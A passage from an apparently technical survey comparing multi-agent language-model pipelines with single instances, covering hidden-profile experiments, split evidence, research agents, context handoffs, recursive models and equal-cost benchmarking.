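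The dispute matters for where the information came from as well as for who gets credit. If the drafts did influence the model, some of the ideas came from outside the run, but the drafts still wouldn't have supplied the whole proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge at that point had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed. There was no run that gave one agent the same number of tokens, so the effect of using many agents can't be separated from the effects of the new model, the tools and the amount of computation. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one instance would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens, so finishing in 88 hours required running many at once. Using many agents therefore saved time, but it is unknown whether a single agent with the same number of tokens,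 or a hundred agents with larger shares of them, would eventually have found the proof.

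## Giving each instance different evidence

Instances that vote, debate or check answers usually work from the same question, so their messages can't add information to it. They can add information when each has evidence that the others lack. A pipeline can divide documents among its instances or have each instance search in a different place.

### When private evidence can help

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the condition for a gain in information, which is the opposite of the one in Proposition 3.1:

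I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0.

The private pieces, X₁ to X_K, must together provide information about the answer, Y, beyond what every instance shares. A sales record that only one instance can read meets this condition if it is relevant to the question and the prompt doesn't already imply its contents. Assigning each instance a different persona doesn't meet the condition, because the personas contain no evidence about the answer.

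Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example of pieces that help only in combination uses three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an answer that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This operation is called XOR. The coin that starts heads up works the same way if three instances each hold one "turn" or "leave" instruction. The coin ends tails up if one or all three of the instructions are "turn". An instance with one instruction can only guess the final face. Learning a second instruction doesn't help, because the third could still go either way. With all three, the answer is certain:

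I(Y;X₁) = 0, I(Y;X₂|X₁) = 0, but I(Y;X₁,X₂,X₃) = 1 bit.

Voting doesn't help here because every instance is guessing. Summaries are also risky. No instruction on its own makes heads or tails more likely, so an instance deciding what to report could reasonably leave its instruction out, which would lose the whole bit of information.

Private evidence therefore makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each instruction reaches the final instance with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All three arrive 72.9% of the time, and the final instance guesses otherwise, so it is right about 86% of the time. With ten instructions, it would be right only 67% of the time.

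### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiments on what are now called hidden profiles. In these experiments, each group member receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts, which reveal the right option once the group combines them. The members don't know that their facts differ.

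*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) includes a task in which four members must choose whether to evacuate to a hill, a town or a city. All four know that the city has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that the town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Each member also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these private facts count against the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the hill, which can be reached by its driveway.

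On three tasks of this kind, accuracy in human groups was 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 instances scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start.

Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single instances with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept those it could solve with all the facts but not with one member's share. This filter guarantees low scores before discussion, at least for GPT-4.1, but not after it.

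To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers changed the discussions on 18 of the tasks.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra instance summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Members exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each member's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row is good evidence that these models could reason from the facts once they had them, and that they failed mostly because they didn't share them. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's 17.3% on these tasks is oddly low compared with the 55.0% it averaged after discussion on the full benchmark.

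In the third row, each member shares one or two facts per round and gives a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. After two rounds, everyone sums up the evidence and votes. This works even though no one tells the members that their facts differ. Just telling GPT-4.1 instances to share everything they knew worked less well, raising accuracy to 46.7% on the three original tasks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a harsher test on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Five instances compared four candidates on ten equally weighted criteria. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of the other six, which favoured the best candidate. The decoy led by 6 points on the six criteria each instance saw, but the best candidate led by 38 points to 32 on all ten.

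These totals would arise if, for example, the decoy led by 12 points on the shared criteria and trailed by 3 on each of the six private ones. An instance would then need to see at least five of the private criteria to rank the best candidate first, so sharing half of them would not be enough.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One instance with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
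| Vote among five instances | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 calls | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among five instances | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Adding votes made the result worse, as expected from Condorcet's theorem when most voters favour a wrong answer. The debate did much better than a vote using similar compute, but still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. It also did worse than the placebo, in which each instance read messages about other questions.

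The placebo probably did better because it broke up the agreement on the decoy. When all four of an instance's peers had also chosen the decoy, the instance abandoned it 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time after reading placebo messages. The same four names appear in every question, so irrelevant messages could push instances towards other candidates more or less at random. The debate's lead over voting therefore can't be credited to the facts the instances exchanged. Every instance mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of the debates.

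A smaller trial with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model that reasons before it answers, had even worse results. The model answered correctly every time when it had all the evidence, but never when the evidence was split among instances. About 94% of its text was reasoning that the other instances couldn't read, which meant that few of the facts reached them.

Both are small open models, and the task is artificial. Anthropic ran hidden-profile tests on much stronger models in August 2026. Groups of four instances chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. In groups running Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. The other models scored between 17% and 36%, which is worse than flipping a coin, because the facts shared by all instances favored the worse option. A single instance with all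 the facts chose the better option nearly 100% of the time.

The Mythos 5 result shows that a strong model can overcome most of the problem without special discussion rules. The scores don't show whether its instances were better at volunteering facts or at taking a lone dissenter seriously.

Listening to a lone dissenter also does harm when the dissenter is wrong. In another Anthropic experiment, an instance made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, but the scouts' evidence overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the liar lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, which are smaller. With completely separate evidence, comparing reports would not have caught such lies or honest mistakes.

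Hidden-profile tests compare a group with a single instance that has all the evidence, much like the central decision maker in the theorem by Ao and colleagues. They measure how well instances communicate, but they aren't a fair test of whether dividing the evidence was worthwhile. If all the facts fit in one prompt, the obvious solution is to put them there. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's single instance, which had all the facts, used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the debate. Private evidence is a better reason to use several instances when the facts are in systems with separate access, are too long to fit in one context, or haven't been found yet.

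### Sharing evidence from real documents

Hidden-profile tasks deliberately make the shared facts misleading, which is unusual in ordinary work. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software. For most of these problems, they looked for a minimal set of facts, meaning that the facts together settle the decision and removing any one leaves it unsupported.

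The researchers then compared three conditions. In the first, one instance received all the facts. In the second, they divided the same facts among a team, and a coordinating instance chose which member spoke and made the decision. In the third, each team member had to find its facts in documents it was given. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 from the second to the third.

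The first drop may be slightly exaggerated, because a problem entered the test only if GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once with all the facts, and no such rule applied to teams. The second drop isn't due to teamwork itself, because a single instance with all the documents would also have to find the facts in them.

Teams lost facts partly because the coordinator asked narrow questions. In some finance problems, one member held all the facts but one. The coordinator almost always called on that member, but might ask for only part of what the member had. On these problems, teams whose members spoke in a fixed order, without a coordinator's question, did 31.4 points better than coordinated teams, compared with 17.8 points better when each member held a single fact. The coordinated teams' extra disadvantage when one member held most of the facts disappeared when Park and colleagues replaced the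 coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute".

Short messages also lost facts. On two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6% of the time when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 tokens gave no further gain.

Team members with nothing useful to report could do more damage than members who reported too little. On 44 tax problems, some members had none of the necessary facts. They did no measurable harm when they had no documents, but the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5% when they had some. Deleting their messages and rerunning only the final decision raised it to 68.9%.

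The transcript contained the necessary facts, so the irrelevant messages must have kept the final instance from using them properly. An ideal reader would have ignored those messages. It is unclear whether the final instance failed because the transcript was longer or because the messages were misleading, but either way, adding a worker whose documents are irrelevant to the question can make a pipeline perform worse.

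Reading earlier messages had mixed effects. Park and colleagues edited finished discussions from two Qwen3 models and had an instance make the final decision again. Adding a correct inference that combined earlier evidence raised the success rate by 5.7 to 17.7 points. Removing passages in which one instance had built on another's mistake raised it by 1.3 to 7.6 points, though only some of those gains were statistically significant.

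Models can learn to communicate better. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on team decisions in finance, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. On new problems with four members, the average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, and the share of problems on which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. The untrained model did as well as the trained one when both based their final decisions on the trained team's discussions, so the improvement came mainly from better discussion. But broader participation isn't always enough. In a separate experiment, a coordinator trained on contracts learned to question every member and kept doing so on merger agreements, but the score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

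### Instances that gather their own evidence

In all these tests, the researchers handed out the facts. Instances with search tools have to find their own.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its multi-instance research system outperformed a single instance of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answers by dividing the work among its instances, while the single instance searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

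The 90.2% is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. As a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. The comparison also doesn't control for token use. By Anthropic's figures, single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent.

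Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. This correlation doesn't prove that a single instance would improve as much with more tokens, but it makes it doubtful that dividing the work among instances produced most of the 90.2% gain.

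*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the open model of that name, describes a similar pattern. On 200 BrowseComp questions, a lead instance with workers scored 68.5%, compared with 66.0% for the best method of managing a single instance's context. The methods ranked in nearly the same order by score as by number of steps.

Instances that search separately can still collect the same evidence. Early versions of Anthropic's system gave workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic gave each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries.

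Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, measured what happens when instances search for the same thing and then vote. They compared this with a pipeline that pools the evidence. In their system, a coordinating instance records each finding and the claims it supports or contradicts. It then looks for gaps and conflicts, and sends out new searchers to resolve them. These are the scores on BrowseComp, starting from eight searchers in each of the last three columns:

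| Model used for searching | One searcher | Vote | Model merges the results | Pooled evidence and follow-up searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 82.4% |

Voting barely raised the score in the first row and lowered it in the other two. That makes sense for questions that depend on several pieces of evidence. If one searcher finds the first half of a chain of evidence and another finds the second, both may lack the right answer to vote for.

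The last column has advantages besides pooling, because the researchers trained the coordinator for this job and it adds more searching through its follow-ups. With the follow-up searches but only one initial searcher, the first row's score was 62.2%, already better than a vote among eight. The coordinator's orderly record of the evidence accounts for a smaller part of the gain, since the score was still 69.3% when the final step received the same findings as plain text. The experiment therefore supports directing searchers to what is missing, but it doesn't separate the benefit of doing so from that of more searching.

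A single instance can also run several searches at once. In *CHART* (2026), researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B to use about 25 searches per question. The version that made about four searches per turn was 4.0 points more accurate than the version that made one, and it needed 4.4 times fewer turns. *W&D* (2026) reports 62.2% on BrowseComp for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with parallel searches, compared with a published 54.9% for GPT-5 at high effort. That comparison is looser because more than the search method differed. Still, a pipeline that searches in parallel should be compared with a single instance that can do so too.

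Newer models already score high on BrowseComp alone, so pipelines have less room to improve the result. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 83.7% with one instance and 86.6% with several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten instances of a pre-release configuration scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single instance. All ten received the full question, so any difference in their evidence came from their searches and messages. In another arrangement, workers received only the lead instance's instructions, and the team scored nearly as high.

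The larger benefit was speed. Anthropic estimates that the team of ten finished 5.9 times faster than a single instance with a limit of 10 million tokens, but cost more. Speed is a good reason to divide a search, but it isn't evidence that the team could find anything one instance couldn't.

### An audit by 45 instances

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments also included a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. All 45 instances had the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine. They coordinated through a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate instance decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent instances to particular parts of the code.

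With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent instances found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about thirteen times as many flaws in total, but about three times as many per million tokens (9.9 versus 3.2).

Much of the remaining difference came from where the instances searched. Anthropic had confined the independent instances to each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of flaws per token. The group also ran for a long time and was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so its total depended partly on when Anthropic stopped it.

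Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The group therefore missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent instances found, even though it used four times as many tokens and could search the same code. Even with the same weights, an instance given a different assignment can find flaws that a much larger effort misses.

The group's instances began with identical prompts, which in other Anthropic experiments led instances to make the same choices. Here they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The forum may have helped by showing them what others were already doing, but confirming this would require a third group of 45 instances with the same freedom to search anywhere, the same number of tokens and no forum.

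## Splitting long tasks across fresh contexts

In the hidden-profile tests, a single instance with all the facts beat groups whose members had to share them with each other. That advantage depends on the instance using everything in its context, which is the third premise of the argument against copies. This premise is least likely to hold when the context is long.

### Accuracy falls as the context grows

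Zhang and colleagues, who developed recursive language models, tested GPT-5 on texts of roughly 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 was good at finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text, even when the input was long. It did much worse on OOLONG, where the model has to sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories and then answer questions about the totals. It scored 44% with 131,000 tokens, less than half of its context window. On a variant that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, it scored 0.1 out of 100 with only 32,000 tokens. The length of the answer may explain part of that low score, since the model has to list all the matching pairs.

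How much text a model can use therefore depends on the task as well as on the size of its context window. Anchan and Sen found the same with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They put irrelevant prose in front of 100 arithmetic problems and sampled each problem twice at each length. The model got the wrong number 5.5% of the time with almost no extra text and 6.0% with 63,000 tokens of it. But the prompt also began with an instruction to give the answer on a line in a fixed format, and the share of replies without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those replies still contained the right number.

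The same model's accuracy fell much faster when the task depended on earlier text. Anchan and Sen gave it a ledger one transaction at a time and asked for the new balance after each. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by ID number. A reversal might undo a deposit from ten steps before, for example, and the model had to look back for the amount. It got 2.7% of transactions wrong when the context was under 2,000 tokens, 29% at 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, and 71% at 36,000 to 45,000.

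Besides length, the model's earlier mistakes contribute to that rise, because they stay in the context and a wrong balance makes every later percentage fee wrong. But leaving out the fees lowers the last figure only to 68%. The model was also using little reasoning and had at most 512 tokens for each step, so a model allowed more reasoning might decline more slowly.

These models are from 2025. The flagship models of 2026 accept longer prompts, but that doesn't show that they use long prompts well.

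### Damaging the context on purpose

If a single instance in effect works from a damaged version of its context, a pipeline might do better. Tran and Kiela tested this by deliberately damaging the text. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B questions that require four linked facts. The single instance and the pipeline each had 1,000 thinking tokens. In the pipeline, a planner split the question into steps, a series of instances worked through them, and another instance wrote the answer.

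| Damage to the text | One instance | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The pipeline scored higher than the single instance only when most tokens were replaced or masked. Tran and Kiela suggest that working in steps helps filter out misleading text. But the pipeline scored almost the same with 70% of tokens replaced as with none, so it may have relied very little on the text. The questions are about general knowledge, and the model could have answered some from memory.

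The experiment confirms that the ranking can reverse, as the theory allows. It is weaker evidence about long contexts, where the text is intact but the model fails to use it. The closest test to that situation added irrelevant sentences, and the single instance still performed better.

### When a fresh start is worth a handoff

An alternative is to pass the work to a new instance before the context gets long. The new instance starts with a short note from the previous one, so it avoids the errors that a long context causes. But the note may leave out something the new instance needs, which is the *handoff loss*. Anchan and Sen use a model to compare this loss with the long-context errors for a task with L steps that must all succeed.

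Let ε(c) be the probability of failing a step when the context holds c tokens. The model works with

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)),

because the chances of success at each step multiply, while these logarithms simply add up. For small values, g is close to the error rate, so 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failure. The task description takes c₀ tokens, each step adds k more, and a handoff note takes s. After t steps, a single instance has a context of c₀ + kt tokens. If a new instance takes over at every step, each one after the first has only c₀ + s + k. The extra cost of the long context at step t, which Anchan and Sen call the attention tax, is

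aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k).

If each handoff costs h in the same units, the advantage of splitting the task is

D(L) = (a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L) − (L − 1)h.

Splitting is better when D(L) is positive. If a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the length of its context, the attention tax is zero and handoffs can only do harm. Tran and Kiela's theorem describes this case.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the equation with a ledger, using plausible but invented numbers. The task description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a note takes 300. The error term is g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c, and the penalty for each handoff is 0.02.

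For a single instance, step t costs 0.002 + 0.000005 × (1,000 + 400t), or 0.007 + 0.002t. A new instance always has 1,700 tokens, which costs 0.0105, and the handoff brings this to 0.0305. The single instance is therefore more reliable on each of the first 11 transactions and less reliable from the 12th onwards. By then it has built up a lead, which takes another ten transactions to disappear. Adding up the steps gives

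D(L) = (L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215),

which becomes positive once L exceeds 21.5, so splitting first wins at 22 transactions.

Replacing the instance after every transaction is wasteful, though, because it pays for a handoff even while the context is still short. When g rises by λ per token, the best number of steps per instance on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)). Here that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. These are the chances of completing the whole ledger without an error:

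| Transactions | One instance | New instance every step | New instance every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

Splitting starts to do better than not splitting at eight transactions if a new instance takes over every five steps, compared with 22 if one takes over at every step. A developer who tried only the one-step version on a short ledger could wrongly conclude that splitting doesn't help.

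### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then used real runs of gpt-oss-20b to measure how its errors rose with context length and how a handoff affected accuracy. For the handoff, they had the model process 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new instance with a note. Excluding percentage fees, the model got 5.2% of those transactions wrong when it continued the conversation and 2.0% wrong when it started from a note of the length used in the main test.

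Accurate notes add no facts about the ledger that aren't already in the conversation, but they gave this model more usable information, probably because the relevant facts were easier to find.

With these measurements, the equation gave a crossover at 10 transactions for a pipeline that changes instances every five. The researchers compared the two methods on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. They counted a run as a success if it handled every non-fee transaction correctly and every note carried the balance forward.

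| Transactions | Predicted, one instance | Predicted, split | Observed, one instance | Observed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% |

Splitting was also more accurate at every length when the researchers scored only the final balance, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4% and 10% to 0%. At 20 transactions the pipeline wrote twice as many tokens as the single instance, mostly in its notes. At 100 they wrote about the same number, so extra writing can't explain the result on the longest ledgers. The single instance also processed ten times as much input at that length, because it reread its growing context at every step.

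The predictions are close, but they are a weaker test of the model than they might seem. Anchan and Sen settled on their method of analysis only after all the runs. They also ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so they didn't observe the crossover itself, and its margin of error runs from 6 to 27. The estimated loss from a handoff was uncertain enough that it could have been zero. The study also covered only one small language model on one task, and even the better method usually failed on long ledgers.

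### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models in 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

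MAKER uses a separate call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of every disk and the previous move. The model, gpt-4.1-mini, replies with the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. For each move, the software keeps sampling answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more often incorrect.

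Suppose each answer is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and errors are independent. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With one error per thousand answers, accepting the first answer for each move leaves practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

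Voting is much less effective when each instance does a longer stretch of work. If an instance wrote out 1,000 moves at a time, only about 37% of its attempts would be free of errors, and almost none would be if it attempted the full puzzle. The number of samples needed therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves each instance makes.

In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen positions, gpt-4.1-mini got no position wrong both times. The full run had more repeated errors than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one at even one position, more votes would have made failure more likely, as happens when most voters share a misconception.

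The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every prompt includes the strategy, so the model never has to plan. Each position has one correct next move under that strategy, and the model nearly always finds it. The positions of the 20 disks also record everything the next call needs. Anchan and Sen point out that over a million steps, losing information in even one handoff per hundred thousand would be ruinous. A summary of a legal argument or a half-finished proof could hardly be that reliable.

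Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight. They also acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, so a single instance with a coding tool could too. The rules, strategy and starting position already determine all 1,048,575 moves, and the pipeline's achievement was to carry them out without error.

### Gains that grow with depth and their cost

MAKER resembles the pipeline in the theorem by Tang and colleagues, whose gains grow without limit as a task gets more steps. As Anchan and Sen describe it, a single instance gets each step right with probability σ, so it completes d steps with probability σᵈ. In the pipeline, N instances answer each step independently, and a selector picks a right answer with probability r whenever there is one. The pipeline succeeds with probability

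[r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

Suppose σ is 0.9, N is three and the selector is perfect. Each step of the pipeline then succeeds with probability 0.999, and its advantage over a single instance compounds with each step. Over 10 steps, the pipeline succeeds 99% of the time and the single instance 35%. Over 100 steps, the pipeline succeeds 90% of the time and the single instance about once in 38,000 attempts.

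A small disadvantage compounds in the same way. If the selector picks the right answer only 85% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.849. This is worse than one instance alone, and the pipeline falls further behind with each added step.

The theorem is of little help in deciding whether to split a task, because it assumes that a single instance doesn't get worse as its context grows and that the pipeline loses nothing in handoffs. All the gain comes from having several tries at each step, which in this example takes three times as many calls. A fair comparison would give the single instance three times the thinking budget. If the extra thinking also raised its accuracy per step to 0.999, the pipeline's advantage would disappear at every depth. Errors that the instances share would also reduce the advantage, since the formula assumes that errors are independent.

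### Calling a model on parts of a long text

Both the ledger and the puzzle come in ready-made steps. A recursive language model has to decide for itself how to divide a long text, which the software stores as a variable for the model's code to search. Zhang and colleagues compared this with several ways of using a single instance. Here are some of their results for GPT-5, with the inner calls going to the cheaper GPT-5-mini:

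| Method | Questions about code | Research questions | OOLONG | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole text in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in a variable, no inner calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text in a variable, with inner calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

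GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions because the text is far larger than its context window, not because its reasoning failed. The summaries were also at a disadvantage, since the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote them to save money.

On the code and research questions, nearly all the improvement came from letting one instance search the text with code. The inner calls mattered more on OOLONG and its variant, where a program can't sort the entries by looking for keywords and a model has to read them. The OOLONG score with inner calls was 20 points higher than without them, and 12 points higher than GPT-5's score with the whole text in its prompt. Each OOLONG question cost $0.43 on average with inner calls, compared with $0.14 for the plain prompt.

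A later test by Apple researchers, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how much the inner calls contribute. With GPT-5, inner calls lowered the score on code questions from 65.2% to 59.5% and on research questions from 89.7% to 86.0%, and raised it on OOLONG only from 50.5% to 53.0%. They helped the open model Qwen3-Coder on all three. When the text fit well within the model's context window, the recursive method often did worse than putting the text directly in the prompt.

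The two studies disagree most about GPT-5 on OOLONG without inner calls, where one reports 36.0% and the other 50.5%. The test has only 50 questions, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. Alizadeh and colleagues also propose a rival method that runs eight programs and chooses among them by agreement, stated confidence and length. It scored higher than the recursive method, but with eight attempts instead of one. Running the attempts in parallel adds little time but still uses more compute than a single attempt.

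*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a smaller replication, found that recursion can lower scores substantially. It tested two open models on 20 questions per condition, with OOLONG texts of at most about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% to 60.0% with inner calls, and to 55.0% when those calls could make further calls. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but its initial score was 0% because the scoring program rejected correct answers that the model had written as long explanations.

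Many of the failures with recursion were also formatting errors. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. Training might eliminate such failures. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of recursive work from a larger model, and its scores when working recursively rose considerably on all four of their tasks.

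Better tools for the inner calls may help too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) replaced plain inner calls with full coding agents that could read files and run programs. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions, compared with 71.8% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In theory, deep recursion can do more than a single instance with the same amount of context, because each inner call has its own context and the total work can be far larger than any one context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that when context size is polynomial in the input's length, a model that makes no inner calls can solve only problems that take polynomial time, while one that can nest its calls deeply enough can solve problems that take exponential time.

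But if the depth of nesting is fixed, recursion is no more powerful than one instance that summarises its context as it goes. Most experiments use a depth of one, so this theorem gives no reason to expect their recursive models to beat a good summariser. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on a set of research questions with a 32,000-token context limit, and Codex-style summaries scored higher than a recursive language model.

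In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that clears its context and continues from its own note counts as a split system. It has the same handoff loss and the same benefit from a shorter context. The gains on ledgers and long documents therefore come from better use of information already in the input, and a developer can often get them by managing one instance's context well. Several instances do have the added advantage of reading different parts of a text at the same time, as the workers in Anthropic's research system do.

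## Comparisons with a single call at equal cost

Whether a pipeline is worth running depends on what else the same computation could do. *ST-Bench* (2026), which tests pipelines on scientific research tasks, reports that the highest-scoring pipeline beat a single GPT-5 answer by 21.1 percentage points but took about 4.5 times as long. GPT-5 might also have improved if it had thought for longer, or answered several times and taken a vote. A win over one quick answer therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from instances working together and how much from more computation.

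Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that researchers' narrow focus on accuracy had made agents needlessly complex and costly, and had led the field to mistaken conclusions about where accuracy gains came from.

### What to hold equal

An equal-cost comparison gives the pipeline and the system it is compared with the same amount of a stated resource. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that could be matched: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. Two different designs can rarely match on all six. For example, five short answers written at the same time may use as many tokens as one long chain of thought but finish sooner. *PACE* therefore asks researchers to declare, before they look at the results, which resources they will match.

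Counting calls understates the cost of a debate, because debaters also have to read each other's answers. Suppose a prompt takes 800 tokens and an answer takes 200. Five instances that answer once and then revise twice make 15 calls, which cost 15,000 tokens. In each of the two revision rounds, each instance also reads four answers of 200 tokens, which adds another 8,000. The debate costs as much as 23 independent answers. In general, K instances over T rounds cost as much as

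KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes (here 0.2).

The pipeline and its rival don't have to use exactly the same amount of computation. If the rival uses no more than the pipeline and does at least as well, that rules out an advantage for the pipeline. To show an advantage, the pipeline must beat a rival that uses at least as much. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a five-answer vote beat a fifteen-call debate on average, which rules out an advantage for debate in that comparison. After Liu and colleagues' training, a ten-call debate beat a five-call vote, but the debate used twice as many calls, so whether it would beat a vote with equal computation remains open.

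*PACE* sorts published comparisons by the kind of rival, or baseline, that the pipeline faced:

| Category | The pipeline's rival | What a win can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One quick answer | The whole system is better than one answer, for whatever reason |
| B | Several independent answers, usually with a vote | Communication may add something to sampling, if the vote was not much cheaper |
| C | A rival under the same limit on a named resource | The pipeline is better under that limit |
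| D | Accuracy measured over a range of budgets | The pipeline is better than the rival at the pipeline's own cost |

*MAC-Bench* (2026) is an example of category C. It gives one agent and four pipelines the same cap on combined input and output tokens, set at 5, 10 or 15 million depending on the task.

### An audit of nine studies

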